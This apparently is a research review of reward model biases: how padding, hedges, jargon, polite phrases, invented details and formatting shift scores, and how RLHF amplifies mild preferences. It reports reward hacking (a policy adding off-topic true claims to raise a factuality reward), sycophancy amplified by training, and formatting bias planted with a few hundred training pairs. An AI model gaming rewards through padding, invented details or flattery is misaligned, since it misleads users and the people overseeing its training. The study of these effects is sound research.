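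Related material in the prompt also made reward models less accurate. Wu and colleagues put a copy of the better answer before the question, with an instruction to ignore it, and the models' accuracy fell by 3 to 43 points. One model dropped from 87% to 44%, perhaps because it penalized the better answer for repeating text the prompt said to ignore. Random strings had far smaller effects, so the amount of irrelevant text seems to matter less than whether a model can connect it to the question.

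### Correct solutions at nearly three times the length

Chatbots rarely write "and true is true", but they often explain too much. *One Bias After Another* tested this kind of padding with school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. Llama then rewrote each correct solution in a "much more verbose way", bringing their average length to 477 words.

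Five reward models scored all three versions. The table shows how often each gave the correct solution a higher score than the wrong one.

| Reward model | Correct solution at ordinary length | Correct solution, lengthened | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
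| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of about the same length. Its 84% therefore came mostly from favouring the longer text rather than from assessing the mathematics. It would presumably have favoured long wrong solutions too, though the researchers didn't test that.

By contrast, padding the correct solution made all four newer models less accurate. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution in 19% of pairs at ordinary length and in 44% when the correct solution was padded. The newer models still chose the correct solution more often than not, so they didn't generally favor brevity over correctness.

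So DeBERTa favors longer answers, but its successors do not, at least in mathematics. Even a single model's results can differ between tests. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized extra words in the mathematics test, yet its scores rise with answer length across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27 (DeBERTa's is 0.61). The two results are compatible because longer answers often contain more information.

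The researchers attribute the reversal to overcorrection. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to discourage verbosity, and may have done so strongly enough to create the opposite bias. The three Skywork models all penalize padding even though they start from different language models, which suggests that their shared training procedure may be the cause. But the researchers did not train the same model with and without the curation, so this explanation remains a guess.

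Dilution would also explain the newer models' results. Both a length penalty and dilution should lower the score of a padded correct answer. A padded wrong answer would distinguish them, because its score should fall under a length penalty and rise under dilution. The researchers padded only the correct solutions, so their results fit both explanations.

Some of the added text may not have been irrelevant either. The language model was told to add more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context, all of which might help a struggling pupil. But a small language model could easily make new mistakes in 300 extra words, and a reward model would be right to deduct points for those.

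The same paper includes an experiment that put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers to factual and mathematical questions. When only the correct answer had this hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. The hedge also lowered the scores of wrong answers. On wrong answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions, the four newer models scored the version without the hedge higher at least 94% of the time.

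Those seven words lowered the newer models' accuracy more, on average, than 300 words of padding did, although the questions were different. Word count therefore seems to be a poor guide to what changes a score. The hedge is relevant content, however, because a reader can use it to decide how far to trust the answer. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer higher than a confident wrong one, but these models did the reverse.

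### Polite phrases and invented details

In all of these tests, the researchers decided in advance what to add. Wang and colleagues automated that choice too. A language model read answers to the same prompt alongside their scores from Skywork-V2-8B and suggested features that might explain the high scores. Other language models then rewrote answers to include a suggested feature while changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair.

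The average difference in score within these pairs measures the feature's effect. The researchers kept features that raised the score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged unfavorably, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the process. They found the triple spaces this way. A typing error in one sampled answer led the search to spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. Spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the score, but extra spaces raised it.

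The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on new prompts, ten of them clearly raised the reward model's score and clearly made Claude less likely to prefer the response. The table shows some of the 17, along with a broader instruction, written by the researchers, to invent details. The scores are averages over three rewriting models, and the implied chance is calculated from the average lead using the Bradley–Terry formula.

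| Addition | Type of question | Change in score | Implied chance of beating the original | How often Claude preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.9 | 72% | 50% |
| Brief clarifications in brackets | The model's own consciousness | +1.7 | 85% | 34% |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.3 | 78% | 39% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.8 | 94% | 21% |
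| Invented quotation from an official | Made-up events | +1.2 | 77% | 13% |
| Invented details in general | Made-up events | +2.5 | 93% | 16% |

"Hope this helps!" is the purest example of irrelevant content in the table. Claude showed no preference for or against it, as expected for a phrase that neither helps nor harms, but the reward model gave it almost a full point. In the HH-RLHF votes that Movva and colleagues analysed, a generic closing question was associated with a win rate of about 54%. Perhaps Skywork-V2-8B learned from choices like those to reward a courteous ending, but more strongly than the raters did. But the phrases, questions and raters all differ, so the gap between 54% and 72% does not measure how much more strongly.

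The clarifications in brackets look more like ordinary padding. One rewrite changed "I'm a computer program" to "I'm a computer program (software algorithm)". The mental health suggestion is harder to classify. It could help someone anxious about a conspiracy theory, but one rewrite offered it to a person who only wanted to hear that Tupac was alive and hiding in Cuba.

Many of the original answers were poor. Most of the language models that wrote them were small, and some answers were curt refusals such as "I can't help with that." Almost any extra sentence might improve such answers, so these results do not show that the same additions would raise the score of a good answer. Dilution and the length heuristic also both predict that bad answers would improve. The study had no human raters, so the researchers relied on Claude and their own reading to decide which features people would dislike.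 That is reasonable for triple spaces but less so for advice about distress.

Invented details do more harm than irrelevant ones because they make an answer less accurate. When somebody asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll, the model originally answered that it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewrite added a denial from Jane Doe, an editor the rewriting model had made up. Raters could have passed on a bias toward invented details more easily than any other bias in the table. A rater who doesn't check sources may well find an answer more convincing if it names an editor, just as people trusted false explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

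The same method measures the effect of decoration more cleanly than votes do. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, bold type raised the score by 0.4 points, lists made no difference, and emojis lowered it by 2.2 points. On how-to questions, lists raised it by 2.3 points, which is probably justified because a numbered list often helps a reader follow instructions. The emoji penalty implies that the plain version should win 90% of the time, but the number of emojis made practically no difference to votes on LMArena.

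### True statements about something else

The Titanic sentence is true, readable and beside the point. Among the published tests, the closest match comes from research on factual accuracy. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined five methods for training language models to make fewer false statements. One of them, FactGRPO, splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and gives a reward that consists mainly of

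S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims and S is the number that the evidence supports. A separate term for relevance adds at most 0.1. This is a fixed rule, not a reward model trained on preference data, so whatever biases the main term has cannot have come from raters.

This rule scores true claims the same whether or not they are relevant. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a language model trained with this reward said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The main term of the reward gave this response 0.93, the score that 13 supported claims out of 13 would get. The response would have scored zero if the model had only said it had no information and made no checkable claims.

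To apply the rule to the salt answers, suppose the claim-splitter finds two true claims in the good answer, two false claims in the bad one, and three true claims in the Titanic sentence.

| Condition | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Titanic sentence | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0/3 = 0 | 0.67 |
| Titanic sentence in both | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.33 |

Both answers gain, and the gap between them halves. In general, adding k true but irrelevant claims to two answers with T claims each multiplies the gap by (1 + T) / (1 + T + k). The rule therefore combines a bonus for extra material with the dilution effect, because it is close to an average, like the averaging rule that fits the group means in Shanteau's bead experiment. As in that rule, an irrelevant claim shrinks the gap less when the answers already contain many claims. A reward can evidently produce the dilution effect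 without learning it from humans.

It is less clear whether a policy learns to exploit the rule. Amatya and colleagues found off-topic true claims in 36% of the biographies from their FactGRPO model and call this reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage). But the figure ranged from 36% to 46% across all the methods that produced long answers, with FactGRPO at the bottom. Its biographies contained about 1.1 such claims on average, compared with 1.4 from the same language model before training. On more general instructions, the average was 4.4 after training and 4.0 before. Adding filler clearly raises the reward, but this training run, which used about a tenth of the published number of steps, did not clearly produce more of it.

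The 36% may also be too high. An LLM decided which claims were irrelevant, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 300. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 99% of the claims the LLM had called relevant but only 55% of those it had called irrelevant. It is hard to judge which true statements are irrelevant, even in biographies, where the topic is a single person.

The Focus section of RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models trained on preferences score a good, on-topic answer above worse alternatives. This is useful as a general test, but the answers can differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of one irrelevant sentence. The GPT-4 judge in Hu and colleagues' 2024 study reacted to unrelated detail in the opposite way to FactGRPO, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

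### How to test for dilution

A proper dilution test would take a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, add the same irrelevant text to both, and see whether the gap between their scores shrinks:

dilution = [r(good) − r(bad)] − [r(good + text) − r(bad + text)]

A positive result means that the irrelevant text has brought the two answers' scores closer together. The average of the two changes in score separately measures the general bonus or penalty for adding the text. In the first section's invented figures for the salt answers, dilution alone gives a result of 1.0 and an average change of 0, while a length bonus alone gives a result of 0 and an average change of 0.5.

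The test needs two answers because a single reward has no neutral point from which to measure how extreme it is. In the psychology experiments, that point was 3.0 or 50%.

Wu and colleagues came closest to this design when they added vacuous phrases to both answers, but their accuracy measure doesn't change when the gap between the two scores shrinks without reversing. Their appendix charts the scores of the better and worse answers before and after each change, but to make the models comparable, they first passed most of the scores through the sigmoid function. This maps scores to between 0 and 1 and shrinks differences among very high scores and among very low ones.

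That compression can make a pure bonus look like dilution. Suppose the good and bad answers score 2 and 0, and the added text gives each 2 extra points. The true gap stays at 2, but on the compressed scale the scores go from 0.88 and 0.50 to 0.98 and 0.88, so the gap appears to fall from 0.38 to 0.10. Wu and colleagues also added phrases to the prompt and mixed them at random for each text, so the two answers did not receive identical additions.

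None of these studies reports how added content changes the gap in score between good and bad answers, which is the result that would show dilution. *One Bias After Another* and the study by Wang and colleagues each have part of the design needed. *One Bias After Another* uses answers known to be right or wrong, but lengthens only the right ones. Its hedging experiment adds the same words to both kinds but does not report the gap between a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one. Wang and colleagues measure how an addition affects each answer's score but do not separate good answers from bad.

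A new test should use pairs of answers chosen by known correctness, not by how far apart the reward model scores them. Some unusually large score gaps are partly due to chance, and almost any change to the text would shrink those on average. People should check that the added text is irrelevant to both answers, as Tetlock and Boettger did with their facts about Robert. The test should also include a string of nonsense as long as the added text. If nonsense shrinks the gap as much as the Titanic sentence does, the model may simply have trouble with cluttered text.

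To test the averaging account, the experimenter could add the same aside to long and short answers and check whether the score gap between long answers shrinks less than the gap between short ones. With an LLM judge, the experimenter could also add a warning that some of the material may be irrelevant, as Igou and Bless did.

A first test might not need new data. Wu and colleagues have already scored both answers in each pair with and without the vacuous phrases, so they could check whether the phrases shrank the gap between the two answers' unsqueezed scores. Wang and colleagues could sort their pairs by the quality of the original answer. If dilution occurs, a phrase such as "Hope this helps!" should raise the scores of poor answers more than those of good ones.

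## Tests that give humans and reward models the same answers

Wang and colleagues found that "Hope this helps!" raised a reward model's score, but did not test whether human raters like the phrase too. A few other researchers have shown the same answers to people and to models. The most thorough of these tests, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), covered five features of AI answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

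### How the test worked

GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to have more of one feature. Rewriting can accidentally change other things, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the result again with less of the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would contain any quirks GPT-4o introduces when it rewrites. For the salt answer, the version with more jargon might attribute the melting to "colligative freezing-point depression", and the sycophantic version might open by praising the question.

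Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from LMArena's users. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions asked about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human judgment. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs. The researchers report a skew rate, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and a miscalibration rate, the share in which a model disagrees with the human majority.

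### Agreement on structure, disagreement on jargon and vagueness

The table gives the results for the reward models, averaged over all four.

| Feature | Human skew rate | Reward models' skew rate | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower | 40.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
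| Vagueness | about 12–22% | about 61% | over 50% |

The paper doesn't print every figure. The limit for length and the human range for vagueness follow from its averages. The vagueness range also assumes that people and reward models differed by less than ten points on sycophancy.

People and reward models both strongly preferred structured answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favor lists, bold text, links and emojis. The low miscalibration rate for structure could largely reflect this shared preference, because two judges who each picked the structured version 90% of the time, at random, would disagree on only about 18% of pairs. There is much less evidence that reward models agree with people about when a list helps.

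The reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon. The raters disliked it, choosing the jargon version in only 19 of the 91 pairs that had a clear winner. The reward models therefore differed from people by failing to penalize jargon, not by favoring it. A rule of always choosing the plainer answer would have disagreed with the raters in 21% of those pairs, far fewer than the reward models did.

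Length is the feature most closely related to irrelevant content, and raters and reward models had opposite preferences about it. The raters preferred the shorter version in 59 of 89 pairs, while the reward models preferred the longer one 60% of the time. The raters therefore showed no sign of the length heuristic, which predicts that people prefer the longer version.

The removal test does not work well for jargon or vagueness. Deleting a technical term usually leaves the sentence incomplete, and a vague answer already has too little content. The largest disagreements are therefore about clarity and detail. Flattery is easier to remove without loss, and the raters were about evenly split on it.

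The three LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. All three are now old models, and GPT-4o was judging its own writing.

### How reliable the human figures are

The human skew rates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, because each feature has about 90 usable pairs. The true rate for length could be anywhere from 24% to 44%. That whole range is below half, so the direction is fairly certain for these questions and raters, but the size of the gap between people and models is not.

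The raters also disagreed with each other a lot. In the paper, a unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. (Some of them could have voted for a tie, which would lower these figures a little.) As a group they leaned towards shorter answers, but they hardly agreed on which of the longer answers should win.

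Much of the miscalibration on these two features may therefore come from noise in the human votes. If people split evenly and unpredictably on flattery, any model will disagree with the majority about half the time, so 40.6% is not a bad result. The raters agreed more on structure (80.7%), jargon (77.3%) and vagueness (85.7%), so the mismatch on jargon and vagueness is more convincing.

The vagueness figures have a different weakness. The questions required expertise, so three of the researchers did the rating themselves. They knew what the experiment was about and could presumably recognize a deliberately vague answer.

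For the other features, the researchers hired raters through Prolific, a company that recruits study participants. Each study used 300 people for 300 judgments, so a typical rater judged only one pair, too few to get bored. The raters had excellent approval records, had passed a test for AI tasks, and had to justify their choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary annotators. A reward model trained on hurried annotators' judgments could therefore disagree with these raters even if it accurately reproduced those annotators' preferences.

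The rewrites are also imperfect. GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but in the paper's example it changed much more. The short version says that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, names two kinds of exercise, mentions cortisol and turns "strengthens muscles" into "muscular fortification through resistance training". A reward model may have liked the extra facts, and a rater may have disliked the pompous wording, as Oppenheimer's readers did. If many of the pairs are like this one, the experiment provides little evidence of how either would react to padding alone.

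The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying mistake, because if GPT-4o had received that instruction, both versions would have kept their lists, and raters would be unlikely to have preferred one of them 90% of the time.

Larger sets of votes give mixed support for the results on length. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyzes 49,383 votes by members of the public in Britain and the United States, who talked to two anonymous chatbots and picked a winner. After controlling for each chatbot's strength, an answer one standard deviation wordier had about 4% lower odds of winning. An answer one standard deviation more sycophantic had 12% higher odds, or a 53% chance instead of 50%. An experiment with 100 pairs could not detect an effect this small. An LLM scored the wordiness and sycophancy, so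 these estimates depend on its judgment.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and LLM judges, and found that factual errors lowered an answer's ratings less than being too short did. People can evidently dislike both answers that are too short and answers that are padded, so the result of a length experiment depends on how long the answers were to begin with.

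### Who chose the answers in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the mismatches. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection, so they examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

They then compared how the features correlated with human and reward model approval on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for a reward model (+0.36). They suggest that the models had picked up small imbalances in human choices and exaggerated them.

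This explanation needs the choices in the training data to be human. Most were not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the collection's original 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings of helpfulness |
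| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule based on labels for harm and refusal |

According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 checked and relabeled most of the answers in the training portion of WildGuardMix, and people audited a sample of 500, though the list credits the labels to humans. The Skywork developers then ranked the answers by a rule, without anyone comparing the two and saying which they liked. The rule puts refusing above complying when a request is harmful, and complying above refusing when it is harmless.

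The version of Skywork in this experiment leaves out about 5,000 of the Magpie pairs. The preferred answer was therefore determined by human ratings in about 9% of its pairs and by ArmoRM's scores in about 71%. The 65.5% and 54.4% figures mostly reflect ArmoRM's scoring, which may or may not resemble the preferences of the people whose judgments shaped it. OffsetBias further complicates the interpretation of these figures because its creators designed it to counteract biases such as a preference for longer answers.

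The subject matter also differs. About half of the Magpie pairs concern mathematics and another 14% concern programming, where a technical term is often the right word, while the raters read answers to everyday questions. That could explain why jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data but only 21% of the time with the raters.

The experiment compares people with reward models that learned mainly from another reward model rather than from human choices. It is good evidence that these particular models differ from these raters, but poor evidence about whether a reward model trained on human choices would inherit its raters' biases.

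### A perfectly learned preference can look exaggerated

The claim that models exaggerate human preferences has a second problem, the one that the padding example in the first section illustrated: a model that has learned a slight preference perfectly still acts on it in every otherwise equal pair. If people really did choose the jargon version 54.4% of the time, the matching bonus would be about 0.18 points and the model's skew rate 100%. A majority vote exaggerates the raters' preference too, but much less:

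chance that at least two of three raters choose jargon = 3p² − 2p³, which is about 57% when p = 0.544

Real rewrites also change other things, which pushes the score up in some pairs and down in others. If these other changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, then

skew rate = Φ(bonus / s)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With a bonus of 0.18 and s at 0.5, the skew rate is 64%. With s at 0.1 it is 96%. Cleaner rewrites therefore raise the skew rate even though the bias stays the same.

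This undermines the evidence that reward models exaggerate the preference for structure. A 65.5% preference in the training data corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 points. If s is about half a point, that bonus alone produces the reward models' 89.5% skew rate. The LLM judges' preference for sycophantic answers is also hard to interpret. A judge that had learned the 53% preference in Prolific's votes could easily choose the sycophantic version in 80% of clean pairs.

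The problem can't explain the results for length and vagueness, where people and reward models fall on opposite sides of 50%. A model that had learned these raters' mild preference for shorter answers would have chosen the shorter version even more often than the raters did. If anything, comparing the models with the human rate understates those mismatches.

A fairer comparison would convert each difference in score into a probability, average the probabilities, and compare the result with the share of individual human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could do this for the reward models without a new experiment. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a model trained on Magpie pairs may learn larger differences in score than human votes would justify. Each pair contains the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest out of five,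 so the winner is much more predictable than when people make a close call.

### Retraining with the feature on the losing answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, keeping the original winner as the preferred answer. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, adding some ordinary pairs from LMArena for structure and jargon.

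The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
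| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. The intervals are probably too wide, because their calculation assumes separate samples before and after retraining, but both tests used the same pairs.

For length, the gap between the models' skew rate and the human rate shrank by more than half, but the models' agreement with people barely increased. A model can prefer long answers as often as people do and still prefer different ones. The raters agreed so little with each other about length that there may have been nothing more for the models to learn.

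The results for structure show the risk of treating a feature as a bias without first checking what people prefer. The reward models already favored structure about as much as the raters did. Retraining weakened that preference and seems to have overcorrected, since agreement with the raters fell slightly, though the drop is within the margin of error.

The method's success is a little surprising. The altered answer had already lost before GPT-4o added jargon to it, so a model could rank the new pair correctly while ignoring the jargon. Pairing an answer with an altered copy of itself would teach the model about jargon more directly.

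### Votes for the shorter, plainer answer

A newer test uses real votes and doesn't rewrite the answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, searched about 140,000 LMArena votes for pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much formatting. They sampled 1,000 of these pairs to create Arena-StyleConflict.

The table shows how often five reward models agreed with the voters, before and after an attempt to reduce the models' biases.

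| Reward model | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| Mean | 32.8% | 50.8% |

On average, the original models chose the longer answer in two-thirds of the pairs where a person had chosen the shorter one. GRM-Llama3.2-3B, one of the four models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, chose the longer answer about as often here as those four did there. The Skywork model's low score is more surprising, because related Skywork models penalized padding in mathematics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the data curation for this model's series, Skywork-V2, as a collaboration between people and AI, so human involvement in the data did not prevent the low score.

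The editing method changes only the last step of a reward model, which multiplies a long list of internal numbers, h, by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results. The researchers find the direction C in which the internal numbers tend to move as a feature such as length increases. They then remove part of the weights along that direction:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

When λ is 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. The researchers chose λ separately for each feature and limited how much accuracy the model could lose on ordinary Skywork pairs. For each new set of answers, the method uses the answers and their scores, but not the votes, to select which features to correct.

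The edit also affected answer length in training. Training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with the original Mistral reward model increased its average answer from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited reward model increased it to only 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers slightly higher after training with the edited reward model, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. With another small language model, the edit shortened the answers and left quality unchanged, though no people judged the answers from either model.

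The scores on Arena-StyleConflict are harder to interpret than they look, because the test contains only votes for the shorter answer. Those votes are probably a minority. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of the votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. If 57% of people would choose the longer answer in every pair, a reward model that best predicted their choices would always pick the longer answer, and would score 0% on this test.

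Now suppose that 80% of people would choose the longer answer in half of the pairs and 34% in the other half. The average is still 57%, but a perfect predictor of majority opinion would score 77%. Nobody knows how the voters' preferences varied from pair to pair, so 50% is not a meaningful pass mark, and a score of 33% doesn't show how far a model is from people's taste.

The gains from editing have the same weakness. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%, so any edit that reduces a model's preference for length will tend to look like an improvement, even if it overcorrects. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it relies on Skywork pairs, most of which ArmoRM labeled.

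A matching test of cases where voters chose the longer, more formatted answer would help, and the researchers could build it from the same votes. If a reward model chose the longer answer 67% of the time in both tests, it would be favoring length regardless of what the voters preferred. If it chose the longer answer 67% of the time in the existing test and 90% of the time in the new one, it would be responding to many of the same things as people, with either an added bias toward length or a reasonable estimate of what most voters would choose.

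## Training experiments on where reward model biases come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues weakened some biases by retraining reward models on altered pairs of answers. That doesn't show that the original pairs caused the biases, because retraining can also weaken a bias that a model had before it saw any preference data. To find the cause, an experimenter has to control what goes into a reward model and see how the biases change.

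### Three possible origins

Suppose a reward model gives an answer about salt a higher score when someone adds an irrelevant sentence about the Titanic. This bias could come from raters who liked padded answers. Alternatively, the raters may have ignored padding, but longer answers in the data usually contained more good reasons, so the model learned to reward length as a shortcut. The bias may also come from the pretrained language model that the developers started from.

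A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even if raters care only about quality. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only length would give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, while one that detected quality perfectly would give no bonus for length. Real models fall in between, so they should rely most on shortcuts like length where quality is hardest to judge.

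The three origins predict different results in four experiments:

| Experiment | Copied from raters | Shortcut | Inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same raters pairs that differ only in padding | They prefer padding | They don't | They don't |
| Keep the pairs, but use choices from raters who ignore padding | Bias disappears | Bias stays | Bias stays |
| Select pairs so that length no longer predicts the winner | Bias mostly disappears | Bias mostly disappears | Bias stays or fades slowly |
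| Keep the data, but start from another pretrained model | Bias stays | Bias stays | Bias changes |

Selecting pairs is the easiest of these, and researchers have done it most often. Unfortunately, it can't distinguish a copied bias from a shortcut.

### How a faithful reward model can produce an extreme policy

A chatbot's habits are poor evidence of what its reward model learned, because the last stage of training can greatly magnify a mild preference. Suppose that, with everything else equal, raters chose the list-like answer 65.5% of the time, which is how often it won in the Skywork data. A reward model that matches this preference without exaggerating it gives the list-like answer a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of writing the list-like answer by e^(0.64/β). The table shows the effect on a chatbot that wrote list-like answers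 20% of the time before this stage.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Structured answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 0.1 | about 600 | 99% |

At β = 1, a chatbot that started at 50% would end at 65.5%, matching the raters exactly. With a smaller β, it would end higher than the raters. So a chatbot that puts nearly everything in lists might have been trained on an accurate model of people who only slightly prefer lists.

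Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. If p is the share of answers that had a feature before training, then

change in share = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over answers with and without the feature, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) means that training can't amplify something the chatbot never does, or always does already.

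They also work out that the effect of light training depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, which can have a different sign from the overall vote margin. For example, suppose raters compare one padded answer with ten plain ones, and it wins 57% of the votes against nine of them but only 5% against the tenth. It gets 52% of all votes, but its average log-odds is (9 × 0.28 − 2.94) / 10, or −0.04, so light training would make padding slightly rarer.

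These proofs assume unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model. To test the link between reward and behavior, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers then used the reward model to pick the best of several new answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. This is good evidence that a gap in reward changes a chatbot's behavior, but they didn't trace the gap back to raters.

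### A few hundred formatted winners

Zhang and colleagues deliberately added a formatting bias to a reward model's training data. They started with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either answer contained bold type, a list or another format they were studying, which left about 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture.

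The table shows how often the reward model preferred the formatted version in a test with 200 formatted answers of each kind. The researchers added bold pairs and list pairs in separate runs.

| Added pairs | Share of the original data | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
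| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

One hundred pairs, less than 1% of the data, were enough to give the model a clear preference for lists. This is less strange than it sounds, because the other pairs contained no formatting and so gave the model no information about it. In the pairs with formatting, the formatted answer always won. No finite bonus for formatting fits a 100% win rate under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model would have kept raising the bonus for as long as training lasted. In real data, formatted answers sometimes lose, which limits the bonus.

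The experiment therefore shows that reward models learn a consistent pattern from very few examples. It doesn't show whether the patterns in real datasets come from raters' tastes, since the researchers chose the winners themselves.

The effect on chatbots was much smaller than under the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues had a reward model with both planted biases choose the best of up to 256 answers to each question. The share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both increases multiply the odds by about 1.4, far less than 600. The candidate answers differed in many other ways that affected their scores, and some questions probably got bold type in nearly every answer or in none.

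Training amplified the biases too. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot directly towards winning answers and away from losing ones. The reward model chose the winners from the chatbot's own drafts. Formatting became more common with every reward model they tried, including the one with no planted bias. Training in rounds, with new drafts each time, increased the bias further. After one round on a third of the questions, the chatbot was about as biased as one trained on all of them at once, and its bias grew over the next two rounds.

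### Length in the early experiments

Much of the concern about length goes back to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used RLHF on three datasets to train chatbots based on Llama 7B, a small and now very old model. One dataset, WebGPT, contains long answers to questions and human raters' choices between them. Training on it increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 98% of the gain in reward disappeared.

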